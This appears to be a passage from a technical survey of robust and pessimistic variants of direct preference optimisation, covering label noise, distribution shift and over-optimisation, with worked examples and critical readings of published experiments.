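In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) aim to protect a model against a change in the prompts. They measure the distance between two distributions by total variation, the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. For each batch of training examples, their algorithm finds the weights within distance ρ of equal weights that give the highest average loss. In a batch of ten, each example starts with 10% of the weight. At ρ = 0.2, the algorithm moves all the weight from the two examples with the lowest losses to the one with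 the highest, which then has 30%.

The algorithm is meant to be robust to new prompts, but it reweights whole examples. If each prompt has only one pair, reweighting examples is the same as reweighting prompts, and a prompt can get extra weight just because its label is wrong. With several labelled pairs per prompt, an algorithm could average out some of those errors before choosing the weights.

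Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference datasets, and tested the model on two other datasets, HHH Alignment and MT Bench. They also trained separate reward models with the same kind of robust loss and tested them on RewardBench.

| Radius ρ | DPO, Unified-Feedback | DPO, HHH Alignment | DPO, MT Bench | Reward model, RewardBench |
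|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 | 72.7 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 | 61.0 |
| 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 | 54.1 |
| 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 | 46.4 |

Robust DPO improved on MT Bench at every radius, but on HHH Alignment the gains were small and appeared only at some radii. Surprisingly, the score on Unified-Feedback itself rose steadily with ρ. Training for the worst case should lower performance on the original distribution, so part of the benefit may come from a general change in training. For example, giving more weight to hard examples makes the gradients larger, because DPO already produces larger gradients on pairs the model ranks wrongly.

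### Groups

If developers know which group each comparison comes from, they can limit the adversary to changing the mix of groups:

minimise over π the maximum, over group weights, of Σ weight of g × average DPO loss in group g

Ramesh and colleagues applied this idea to DPO in 2024 as group-robust preference optimisation (GRPO, an abbreviation also used for the unrelated group relative policy optimisation). After each step, the usual algorithm increases the weight of any group with a high loss, then trains on the reweighted data.

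In the earlier example of engineers and cooks, who prefer a technical answer 90% and 30% of the time, the best fit to the whole dataset is a 78% preference for technical answers. The average loss is then 0.38 for engineers and 1.13 for cooks. The group-robust solution is 50%, which means the model has no preference between the two kinds of answer. The adversary produces this solution by giving cooks two-thirds of the weight. Both groups then have a loss of 0.69, which is an improvement for cooks but worse for engineers.

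This compromise is needed only if the model cannot tell the groups apart. If the prompt shows that a question is about cooking, a single model can satisfy both groups. The method assumes that somebody has defined the groups and that each has enough data, and it does not address disagreement within a group.

### Rare cases and wrong labels

All these methods can give hard examples more weight. This is appropriate when an example is hard because it is rare, such as a request from a small group of users, but an example can also be hard because the annotator clicked the wrong button, in which case the method gives extra weight to a wrong label.

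Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, designed Dr. DPO for the second case. Its loss is

Dr. DPO loss = −β′ log( average of exp( −φ(m) / β′ ) )

where β′ is a temperature, separate from DPO's β. The gradient gives each pair a weight proportional to exp( −φ(m) / β′ ), so a higher loss now means a lower weight. At the recommended β′ = 1, exp( −φ(m) ) is simply σ(m), the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's choice. Dr. DPO then maximises the average of these probabilities, whereas DPO maximises the average of their logarithms. A probability cannot fall below zero, so one mislabelled pair can do only limited damage. Its logarithm has no such limit.

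Suppose a dataset has two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 2.0. At temperature 1, the two methods assign these weights:

| Method | First pair (loss 0.1) | Second pair (loss 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50% | 50% |
| KLDPO | e^0.1 / (e^0.1 + e^2) = 13% | 87% |
| Dr. DPO | e^(−0.1) / (e^(−0.1) + e^(−2)) = 87% | 13% |

DPO's gradient also contains the factor σ(−m), which is 0.10 for the first pair and 0.86 for the second. With this factor included, the second pair supplies 90% of the total gradient weight under DPO, 98% under KLDPO and 58% under Dr. DPO. Dr. DPO therefore still learns from the pair it down-weights, but much less than DPO does.

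Both methods are presented as following from DRO, but they have opposite effects because Wu and colleagues maximise the average log-likelihood over the ambiguity set. A high log-likelihood is a low loss, so this finds the most favourable distribution in the set. They call the result a worst case, but in the two-pair example the Dr. DPO loss is 0.65, well below the plain average of 1.05. Dr. DPO is better understood as optimistic, because it assumes that the true data look more like the pairs the model already fits.

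Whether high-loss pairs are mostly errors or mostly rare cases depends on the data and cannot be determined from the loss alone. A pair about an unusual but dangerous request may have a high loss because the model has rarely seen anything like it, and Dr. DPO would give that pair less weight. Having other people relabel a sample of high-loss pairs would show which kind is more common. At the start of training, neither method has any effect because every margin is zero and all losses are equal.

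### Random flips

A more restricted adversary may change only the labels. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers turns the margin m into −m, and φ(−m) = φ(m) + m. If each label flips with probability ρ, the expected loss for a pair is

(1 − ρ) φ(m) + ρ φ(−m) = φ(m) + ρm

This is label smoothing, also called conservative DPO or cDPO, which trains as if every label had a fixed chance of being wrong. An adversary who may flip with a probability of at most ρ does so only when it increases the loss, which means only when m is positive. The worst-case loss is therefore

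φ(m) + ρ max(m, 0)

and equals label smoothing for every pair the model ranks correctly. They differ on pairs ranked wrongly, where smoothing weakens the correction and the worst-case loss leaves it at full strength.

Both losses are lowest when the margin m is ln( (1 − ρ) / ρ ), provided ρ is below one half, whereas DPO would keep widening the margin. At ρ = 0.2 the best margin is ln 4, or about 1.39, where the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 80%.

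Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, take a different approach, called rDPO. They assume that random flips have corrupted the labels at a known rate ε, and look for a loss whose average over those flips equals the DPO loss on the clean labels:

rDPO loss = ( (1 − ε) φ(m) − ε φ(−m) ) / (1 − 2ε) = φ(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε)

The correction has the opposite sign to label smoothing. At ε = 0.2 the loss is φ(m) − m/3, which falls without limit as m grows, so no finite margin minimises the loss for a single pair.

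This makes more sense with repeated labels. Suppose A is truly better than B, five annotators compare them, and one label gets flipped. With m as the margin of A over B, the total losses are:

- DPO: 4φ(m) + φ(−m) = 5φ(m) + m, which is lowest at m = 1.39.
- Label smoothing with ρ = 0.2: 5φ(m) + 1.6m, which is lowest at m = 0.75.
- rDPO with ε = 0.2: 5φ(m), exactly the loss for five correct labels.

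rDPO undoes the effect of the flip, whereas smoothing makes the model more cautious than the noisy labels alone would. The risk with rDPO is that most datasets have one label per pair. A model large enough to memorise individual pairs can lower the rDPO loss by widening the margin on every recorded label, including the wrong ones, and it does so more aggressively than under DPO. The correction works only if the model has to learn patterns that many pairs share.

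Chowdhury and colleagues' theory assumes a log-linear model and a starting model that covers the features well. Under those assumptions, reaching a given accuracy takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as with clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

Their main experiment trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier providing the true reward. With 40% of the labels flipped at random, rDPO reached a mean reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. DPO on the noisy labels reached 0.88 and label smoothing 0.83. This test favours rDPO because the flips were independent and equally likely for every pair, as its derivation assumes. On Anthropic's HH dialogues, with ε set to 0.1, rDPO improved Llama 2 7B's win rate over the SFT model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for label smoothing.

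Wu and colleagues compared the same methods with Dr. DPO on the HH data, using Pythia 2.8B and randomly flipped preference labels. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly. The win rate is measured against the dataset's preferred answers, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Method | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
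|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| Label smoothing | 63.5 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO did best throughout, even without added flips. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the original HH labels already contain errors. However, Dr. DPO and rDPO had higher win rates with 40% of the labels flipped than with none, while their accuracy fell. Wrong labels should not improve a model's answers. The flips may slow the model's departure from the reference model and so delay over-optimisation, or the increase may be random variation. Either way, Dr. DPO's 12.7-point lead over DPO at 40% is hard to attribute to better handling of wrong labels alone.

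Real annotation errors are rarely so uniform. People make more mistakes on close calls and on subjects they don't know, and they may share a bias towards long or flattering answers. If most annotators make the same mistake, the wrong label becomes easy to predict and has a low loss, so Dr. DPO would give it a high weight. People may also corrupt labels deliberately, and the guarantees of a method that assumes random flips don't hold when someone chooses which labels to flip.

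### Uncertain preferences

Some datasets record how confident the judge was, which helps to separate close calls from clear ones. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, use this information in DPO-PRO. It starts from an estimate q of the probability that the first answer is better, taken from several votes, a judge model or a reward model. The adversary may replace q with any p that satisfies

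(p − q)² ≤ ρ q(1 − q)

This is a chi-squared ball, which allows the largest changes when q is near one half. The worst p, clipped to the range 0 to 1, is q − √( ρq(1 − q) ) if the model favours the first answer and q + √( ρq(1 − q) ) if it favours the second. Training then uses the loss pφ(m) + (1 − p)φ(−m), which amounts to DPO with probabilistic labels plus a penalty on confident margins. The formula is exact and adds almost no computation.

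At ρ = 0.1, the best margin for a pair with q = 0.95 is 2.0, compared with 2.9 without the adversary. For q = 0.7, it is 0.2 instead of 0.8. For q = 0.55, it is zero, so the method ignores the pair. If the dataset has only one definite label per pair, q is 0 or 1, so the adversary cannot change it and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. Developers can smooth such labels first, but this assigns the same uncertainty to every pair.

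To test the method, Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, with a reward model supplying the true preferences. They mixed each true preference q with its reverse, giving (1 − α)q + α(1 − q). The table gives win rates against the dataset's preferred answers, as judged by the same reward model.

| Method | No noise | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
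| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

At α = 0.3, both DPO and Dr. DPO scored higher than DPO-PRO on this measure, although Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO outperforms the baselines at every noise level. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DPO-PRO trailed both methods without noise and at α = 0.3, and led only at α = 0.6.

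That last setting, α = 0.6, is unusual because it turns a true preference of 90% into 42%, so the training labels favour the worse answer on average. All the mixed preferences lie between 40% and 60%, and at ρ = 0.1 the best DPO-PRO margin for all of them is zero. The method therefore did best by learning as little as possible. That is sensible when the labels are usually wrong, but the baseline to beat would be the SFT model with no preference training.

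In a second, practical test of DPO-PRO, Llama 3 8B wrote rules for allocating phone calls in a maternal health programme. Without noise, DPO-PRO won 35% of comparisons and DPO 55%. At α = 0.3, DPO-PRO won 64% and DPO 45%. DPO-PRO improved greatly when its labels got worse, which, as with Dr. DPO, raises doubts about the stability of the measurement.

### Several changes at once

*TPO* combines three adversaries, each with its own radius. The first flips labels, which gives the worst-case loss φ(m) + ρ max(m, 0). The second makes a small change δ to the prompt's embedding, the list of numbers with which the model represents it. The third changes the mix of groups. In simplified form, the objective is

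minimise over π the maximum, over group weights, of Σ weight of g × average in group g of max over δ of [ φ(m) + ρ max(m, 0) − (γ/2)|δ|² ]

where m is the margin after the change to the prompt, and γ sets the price of changing it. Each training step first searches for a harmful δ for every example, then raises the weights of groups with high losses, and finally updates the model. The search makes training more expensive, because each trial change needs another pass through the model. The theoretical guarantee, again for log-linear models, depends on the size of the smallest group.

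The main experiment used short texts from a dataset of emotions. The researchers simulated group shift by sorting examples into six clusters of similar texts and changing the mix of clusters, prompt shift by replacing words with synonyms, and preference shift by moving between two reward functions. The table gives ranking accuracy in the worst group for Qwen2.5 0.5B.

| Method | Group shift | Prompt shift | Preference shift | All three |
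|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| WDPO | 78.9 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 78.8 |
| *TPO*, groups only | 76.8 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 76.1 |
| *TPO*, prompts only | 80.4 | 81.1 | 83.0 | 79.7 |
| *TPO*, labels only | 78.0 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 76.1 |
| *TPO*, all three | 81.7 | 82.6 | 82.3 | 79.9 |

The full method did best in three of the four columns. Among the single-adversary versions, the one that changes the prompts helped most against all three kinds of shift. The adversaries therefore do not seem to protect mainly against their own kinds of shift, or the groups-only version would have led under group shift and the labels-only version under preference shift. The groups-only version, which is equivalent to Ramesh and colleagues' method, barely improved on DPO even under group shift. Small changes to embeddings probably act here as general regularisation, which keeps the model from relying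 on fine details of the training text.

How the older methods rank also depends on the base model. With Llama 3.2 1B, plain DPO had a higher average accuracy than WDPO under every shift. Ranking accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model writes.

### Choosing the radius

The usefulness of a robust loss depends on its radius, and training data alone cannot show how large a shift to expect. The approximation behind WDPO assumes a radius that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training comparisons. This is appropriate when the radius is meant to cover sampling error, because a larger dataset represents its source more accurately. But collecting more comparisons from existing users does not reduce a real shift in who the users are, so a shrinking radius is unsuitable for that case.

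Mandal and colleagues' results show how sensitive performance can be to the radius ρ. With the same data and distance measure, their reward model did best at ρ = 0.2 and collapsed at 0.4, while robust DPO still improved on standard DPO in two of three tests at 0.6 or above. Picking the best radius after seeing the test scores also overstates what a developer could achieve, because in practice the developer must choose it without access to the shifted data.

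The radius is easiest to interpret when the adversary changes something countable. Moving from 80% engineers and 20% cooks to 20% engineers and 80% cooks shifts 60% of the probability, so a group radius of 0.6 in total variation would cover it. A company could base the radius on its plans for new markets.

Repeated annotation gives an estimate of the label error rate. If two annotators make independent errors at rate ε, they agree with probability 1 − 2ε(1 − ε). The 65% agreement among human raters of Reddit summaries, mentioned earlier, would imply an ε of about 0.23. This probably overstates the error rate, because some disagreement reflects differences in taste.

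Chowdhury and colleagues instead suggest choosing ε by cross-validation, training with several values and comparing the resulting models on held-out pairs. This can work even if the held-out labels are noisy, because uniform random flips shrink the differences in accuracy between models without changing how the models rank. But at a flip rate of 0.4, a true difference of 5 points appears as 1 point, so the held-out set has to be large. If the errors are systematic, the held-out labels share them, and cross-validation will favour the model that reproduces them best.

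For other kinds of shift, developers could hold out all the data from one source, such as a country or subject, and pick the radius that works best on that data. This tests a naturally occurring shift, although later shifts may be different.

### Artificial and real shifts

Many of these experiments simulate preference shift by mixing two reward functions:

r = αr₁ + (1 − α)r₂

A model is trained on preferences generated at one value of α and tested on preferences generated at other values. The method requires few resources, and because the researchers know both rewards exactly, they can control the size of the shift and measure performance at every step.

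Real changes in preference are less orderly than these simulated ones. The simulations vary only the balance between two known rewards, whereas new users may care about something that neither reward measures. The simulated annotators also follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, without cyclic preferences or shared biases. Prompts and answers often come from the same source throughout, although new users usually bring new questions.

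The rewards may also be too similar to test robustness. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on pairs of ArmoRM objectives, such as correctness and helpfulness, and evaluated it on five objectives, including coherence and honesty. WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five, whichever pair they trained on. But a generally better answer tends to score higher on all such measures, so the gains could reflect better training overall rather than robustness. A stricter test would use conflicting objectives, such as brevity and thoroughness, and check whether the robust model gives up a little brevity to be much more thorough.

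Mandal and colleagues' tests on separate public datasets are closer to real use, because different people assembled the datasets for different purposes. The gains in these tests were mostly between 1 and 3 points on MT Bench and close to zero on HHH Alignment. The Reddit-to-news comparison by Karouzos and colleagues would be another suitable test, because it measures the quality of new answers in a domain with its own conventions.

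Even a well-chosen radius gives little protection against the shift that occurs when a model comes to favour new answers during training. *TPO* keeps the answers fixed because an offline dataset contains no others. KLDPO, Dr. DPO and Mandal and colleagues' method only reweight existing comparisons, which cannot show whether the new answers are good. WDPO allows for small changes around those comparisons.

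## Pessimism as a guard against over-optimisation

Pessimism addresses a model's shift towards answers that nobody compared, which robust losses largely do not. It treats answers for which the data provide little evidence as worse than their estimated reward. Suppose the estimated reward is 1.0 ± 0.1 for answer A and 1.2 ± 1.0 for answer C. DPO and RLHF favour C because its estimate is higher. A pessimistic method compares the lower ends of these ranges, 0.9 and 0.2, and favours A.

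Pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, which studies how to choose good actions using only a fixed record of past ones. Researchers in that field have worked out how much data such methods need, and DPO theorists use their standard to judge whether a method resists over-optimisation.

### Measuring coverage

The standard depends on how well the dataset covers a policy, which here means any way of assigning probabilities to answers. If μ(y) is the share of the dataset's answers that are y, the concentrability coefficient of a policy π for one prompt is

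C(π) = Σ π(y)² / μ(y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. With many prompts, the coefficient is the average over them. It equals the average of π(y)/μ(y) over the answers that π would give, so it is large when π often gives answers that are rare in the data. Its lowest value is 1, for a policy that gives every answer exactly as often as the dataset does.

Suppose A makes up 49% of the answers in the data, B 50% and C 1%, where C is a bad answer that won a comparison by luck, as in the earlier example. A policy that always answers A has a coefficient of 1/0.49, or about 2. A policy that always answers C has a coefficient of 1/0.01, or 100, the highest of any policy.

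Single-policy concentrability is the coefficient of one policy chosen for comparison, called the comparator. If the comparator always answers A, this coefficient is about 2. All-policy concentrability is the highest coefficient of any policy the model could represent, which here is 100.

These coefficients matter because they link errors on the dataset to errors on a policy's own answers. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

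average reward error under π ≤ √( C(π) × mean squared error on the dataset )

If the mean squared error is 0.01, the estimated value of always answering A is off by at most 0.14, but the estimate for always answering C could be off by as much as 1.0. The error on C can be that large because only 1% of the answers are C, so an error of 1.0 there adds just 0.01 to the mean squared error.

### Why the comparator's coverage is enough

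Write V for a policy's true average reward and V′ for its estimated one. The amount by which a trained model π falls short of the comparator, here A, splits into three parts:

V(A) − V(π) = [ V(A) − V′(A) ] + [ V′(A) − V′(π) ] + [ V′(π) − V(π) ]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because training picks the policy with the highest estimate. The last bracket is over-optimisation, the amount by which the estimate flatters the trained model. Without pessimism, that model could be almost any policy, so a bound on the last bracket has to allow for the worst-covered one. If the estimates are pessimistic enough never to exceed the truth, the last bracket cannot be positive either. Only the first remains, and it depends on how well the data cover the comparator. (Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the actual proofs measure each reward relative to the dataset's average answer.)

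The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the coefficient in the bound. In the example, a guarantee based on all-policy concentrability requires about 50 times as many comparisons as one based on the policy that always answers A.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, treat a guarantee that depends only on single-policy concentrability as proof that a method is robust to over-optimisation. Such a guarantee means that the trained model will do about as well as any policy the data cover well. If the reference model generated the data, its concentrability coefficient is 1, so training should never make the model much worse. If a pessimistic method succeeds on data where other methods over-optimise, those methods fail because they use the data badly, not because the data contain too little information.

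The guarantee describes how errors shrink as data accumulate, but not how large they are. The bound that Huang and colleagues prove for their own method contains the factor e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward. The number of comparisons needed for a given error bound grows with the square of this factor, which is about 485 million at R = 5. They regard this exponential dependence as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. Coverage can also be poor for long answers, even if a policy stays close to the data at every step. A coverage coefficient of 1.05 per token multiplies to about 17,000 over 200 tokens.

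The theory also assumes that the annotators' preferences are correct. Pessimism guards against chance errors where data are sparse, but not against a preference the annotators share for long or flattering answers.

### χPO

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to produce pessimism. The KL penalty averages the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y), whereas the possible error depends on the average of the ratio itself. If the reference model generated the dataset, π_ref equals μ and the average ratio is C(π), so penalising it penalises poor coverage. This penalty is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, up to constants, and the method is called χPO.

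A χ² penalty alone would let the best policy give some answers a probability of exactly zero, and DPO's change of variables fails there. χPO therefore uses the χ² and KL penalties together. The derivation then follows DPO's, and the loss changes in one place. With t for the ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), log t becomes t + log t:

loss = −log σ( β (t_w + log t_w) − β (t_l + log t_l) )

The full version also clips the difference inside σ to between −2R and 2R.

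The two losses behave similarly for small changes in an answer's probability but differ for large increases. Making an answer 50 times as likely as under the reference model requires its reward to exceed that of an unchanged answer by β ln 50, or 3.9β, under DPO and by about 53β under χPO. At β = 0.1, this means annotators must be estimated to prefer the answer 60% of the time under DPO and 99.5% of the time under χPO. In general, the best policy under DPO's penalty can multiply an answer's probability by up to about e^(R/β), compared with about 1 + R/β for χPO. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are roughly 22,000 and 11.

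β still needs tuning. Huang and colleagues' bound has one term that grows with β, because a strong penalty stops the model from learning, and another that shrinks with it. The best value depends on how well the data cover the comparator, which is usually unknown. Without that knowledge, χPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to the square of the coefficient. Huang and colleagues also construct a problem in which χPO does well with a suitable β, while every β makes DPO either over-optimise or learn too little.

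χPO's guarantee also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. For more general preferences, which may contain cycles, it is provably impossible for any method to have a guarantee based on single-policy concentrability alone. An iterative version of χPO that trains against itself does have a guarantee for these preferences, but it requires a stronger coverage condition.

A more practical difficulty is that χPO assumes the reference model generated the data. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that χPO can fail when this assumption doesn't hold. In their example of a bad answer that is preferred by chance, the initial model gives all three answers equal probability, although the bad one is rare in the dataset. An answer's probability can therefore at most triple, and χPO allows this for a reward gain of only 3.1β. The penalty is small because the answer is common under the reference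 model, even though the data contain little evidence about it.

χPO also does little for good answers that lose by chance. Cutting an answer's probability to a hundredth takes a reward deficit of 5.6β under χPO, hardly more than the 4.6β under DPO.

### DPO with a supervised term

Adding an imitation term to DPO, already mentioned as a repair for likelihood displacement, is another form of pessimism. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive it from a game between the model and an adversary who chooses the reward function r:

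maximise over π the minimum, over r, of η × [ average r under π − average r under a baseline − β × KL( π ‖ π_ref ) ] + loss of r on the comparisons

The adversary chooses a reward function that gives the model's answers low rewards, but a function that contradicts the comparisons has a high loss. The adversary therefore cannot lower the reward of a well-covered answer much, but it can lower that of an answer with a single lucky win. The coefficient η sets how much lowering rewards counts in the adversary's objective. The baseline is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

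To turn this into a loss, Liu and colleagues swap the order of the two players. For any fixed r, the best policy is the one from DPO's derivation, and it contributes β log Z(x). Writing the baseline answer's reward in terms of that policy produces another β log Z(x) with the opposite sign, so the two cancel. If the baseline is the dataset's preferred answers, what remains is

loss = DPO loss − ηβ log π(w|x)

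plus a constant. This is the earlier repair with λ = ηβ. Liu and colleagues point out that β in ordinary DPO only scales the gradient of each pair, whereas the new term also changes its direction.

In the earlier example, A beat B 99 times and C beat A once. Suppose β = 0.1, λ = 0.01, and training has reduced B's probability to nearly zero. Raising C's probability from 2% to 75% at A's expense would lower the total DPO loss by about 0.2, but it would raise the total weighted imitation loss by about 1.3, because A is the preferred answer in 99 of the 100 pairs. Training with DPO alone would lead to that change, but with the imitation term the model keeps answering A.

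The same imitation term is harmful when C is an excellent answer that lost its only comparison. Because C is never the preferred answer in the data, the term moves probability away from it. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that this second type of reward hacking can occur whatever weight the imitation term has.

The derivation also depends on swapping the players, which is valid only if the set of possible reward functions is convex or close to it. Roughly, this means that blending any two functions in the set gives another function in the set. Linear models meet this condition, but neural networks of a fixed design generally do not. Huang and colleagues prove that, without convexity, the combined loss can lose its single-policy guarantee. The imitation term may still help language models in practice, but the proof of the guarantee does not cover them.

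### POWER-DL and reward-model distillation

Rashidinejad and Tian designed POWER-DL for data that may come from any source. Its first part, POWER, also maximises reward against an unfavourable reward function, but replaces the KL penalty with a weighted entropy,

−Σ weight(y) × π(y|x) × log π(y|x)

Entropy rewards a policy for spreading its probability, and the weights vary this effect between answers. Because the weighted entropy term does not measure distance from the initial model, POWER can learn an answer that the data cover well even if the initial model would rarely have given it. χPO might prevent the policy from learning the same answer because the change is too large. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that POWER competes with the best policy the data cover.

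The second part of POWER-DL, dynamic labels, protects good answers that lost by chance. The gradient on a pair is proportional to the difference between its label, usually 1 for the recorded winner, and the model's probability that this answer wins. If the model's probability is 0.5, a label of 1 gives a difference of 0.5, but a label of 0.6 gives only 0.1. The method changes the labels during training so that the gradients of untrustworthy pairs shrink and the model stays near its initial behaviour on them.

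Across several settings, in experiments with existing data and with answers from the initial model, POWER-DL improved on DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. DPO and SimPO sometimes lost a lot of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while POWER-DL maintained or improved its accuracy. The GSM8K results matter because a method could raise chat scores while weakening abilities that the judge does not test.

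Fisch and colleagues (2024) reintroduce an explicit reward model in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They train the language model so that its margin on each pair matches the difference between the reward model's two scores, which gives the margin a finite target, unlike in DPO. They add pessimism by using a family of reward models instead of just one. However, the method brings back the extra training stage that DPO was meant to remove.

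### PEPO

Pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation (PEPO), from Barla and colleagues, estimates uncertainty without a reward model or information about where the answers came from. It splits the comparisons into disjoint subsets and trains a separate model on each with a loss close to DPO's. For each answer, PEPO takes the lowest probability any of these models gives, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

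Suppose three members of an ensemble give these probabilities, and only the third was trained on the comparison that C won by luck:

| Answer | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Lowest | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 24% | 24% | 75% |
| B | 28% | 17% | 6% | 6% | 19% |
| C | 2% | 3% | 70% | 2% | 6% |

Averaging the members would give C a probability of 25%. Taking the lowest value leaves it with 6%, because an answer needs support from every member to remain likely. (The exact version first puts the members' implicit rewards on a common scale, which the example leaves out.)

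The same rule could suppress a good answer. If C were excellent but one member had learned to give it a probability of 2% because C had lost a comparison by chance, the other two members could not offset that low probability. PEPO is meant to guard against bad answers that look good, but it may suppress good answers more often.

The members' loss adds a second source of pessimism. It is −log σ(margin + λ), where a positive λ lowers the margin learned from a given record of wins. In the theory, λ depends on how often a pair occurs, so k wins in n comparisons count as a winning probability of k/(n + 2). For example, 99 wins out of 99 count as 98%, and one win out of one counts as 33%. In practice, Barla and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for every pair and found that its value made little difference.

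Nobody can calculate the rescaled probability of a whole answer, because that requires a sum over every possible text. PEPO can still sample from the rescaled distribution. It draws an answer from one member and accepts it with probability equal to the lowest probability any member assigns to that answer, divided by the probability the proposing member assigns to it. In the example, Member 1 proposes A 70% of the time, and PEPO accepts it with probability 24/70. The lowest probabilities for all the answers add up to 32%, so PEPO accepts 32% of proposals and needs about three attempts per answer on average.

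After more training, the members disagree so much that the acceptance rate approaches zero. Answering AlpacaEval's 805 prompts this way took about 80 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Barla and colleagues therefore used a faster version in their main experiments. For each possible next token, it takes the lowest probability that any member assigns, then rescales these probabilities over the vocabulary to sum to one. This took about 1.25 hours on the same hardware, including judging. They prove that the faster version is even more pessimistic than the original.

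Training takes about as much compute as DPO. The members share one frozen base model and differ only in small sets of added weights, and each trains on only its own part of the data. With four members on four processors, a pass took 0.90 hours instead of 3.61. Generation is still slower than with DPO because every member must compute probabilities for every token.

### PEPO's results

Barla and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and measured their win rate against the SFT model they started from, with Llama 3 70B as the judge. DPO's win rate rose over the first few passes and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and then levelled off when it used three ensemble members for Llama 8B or two for the 7B models. Adding more members could make the 7B models worse, because each member had less data to learn from.

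Barla and colleagues rule out early stopping because the DPO checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss was not the best one and, they argue, developers cannot monitor answer quality during training. This goes too far, since they themselves had answers from every training pass judged.

The comparison with the other pessimistic methods gives each one its best pass:

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised term |
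|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

The alternatives were scored at their best pass, so any later decline did not count against them, and PEPO's lead does not come only from avoiding that decline. However, the error ranges cover only variation between prompts. All experiments used one random seed, so another run might change a lead of 5 points. The supervised baseline also imitated both preferred and rejected answers, to approximate the source of the data. Liu and colleagues imitated only preferred answers, so this comparison does not fully test their method.

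A small simulation isolates the effect of a mismatch between the data and the reference model. It has three possible answers, which occur in the data 4%, 93% and 3% of the time, and the most common one is best by 0.5 in average reward. When the reference model had the same frequencies, χPO and PEPO both beat DPO. When the reference model instead gave 99.95% to a worse answer and 0.025% to the best, PEPO still found the best answer, but χPO did not. At the β used, 0.001, χPO would give the best answer a probability of only about 12% even if it knew the rewards exactly, because a higher probability would depart too far from the reference model.

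Barla and colleagues' proof covers only the tabular case, where the list of prompts and answers is finite and the model can set every probability separately. The proof also requires more members than the two to four used in the experiments. For one prompt, three answers and 95% confidence, the formula gives 19 members. For answers of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, it gives more than 16,000. The experiments are therefore evidence that the idea works in practice, but they do not demonstrate the theorem.

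PEPO also produces a sampling procedure instead of a single trained model, so it can be the last step of a pipeline but not an intermediate one. It could not replace the DPO stage of Olmo 3, for example, because reinforcement learning follows that stage. Barla and colleagues did not measure refusals or attack success. Requiring the ensemble's members to agree might help to block harmful answers that only one member favours, but it could also weaken a refusal that one member had not learned.

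### When the source of the data is unknown

χPO needs the probability of each answer under the model that wrote it. Developers often cannot obtain this. UltraFeedback, for example, includes answers from GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. Barla and colleagues summarise which DPO-like methods have a single-policy guarantee in each case:

| | Tabular case | General classes of policy |
|---|---|---|
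| Source known | PEPO, χPO, DPO with supervised term | χPO; DPO with supervised term if the class is convex |
| Source unknown | PEPO | Open problem |

The last cell describes the usual situation, in which a neural network is trained on other models' answers. Barla and colleagues consider this case the most important question their work leaves open. Ensembles work well in the tabular setting because each answer's estimate depends on comparisons that involve it, so members trained on different comparisons make different errors. But a neural network generalises from one answer to another, so members that share a base model may make the same errors. Their agreement would then not be evidence that an answer is good.

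POWER may partly solve this, though Barla and colleagues do not discuss it. Rashidinejad and Tian claim a guarantee that covers general function classes and does not assume that the initial model generated the data. That guarantee would fill the cell unless reducing their robust objective to a single loss relies on convexity, as it does for Liu and colleagues.

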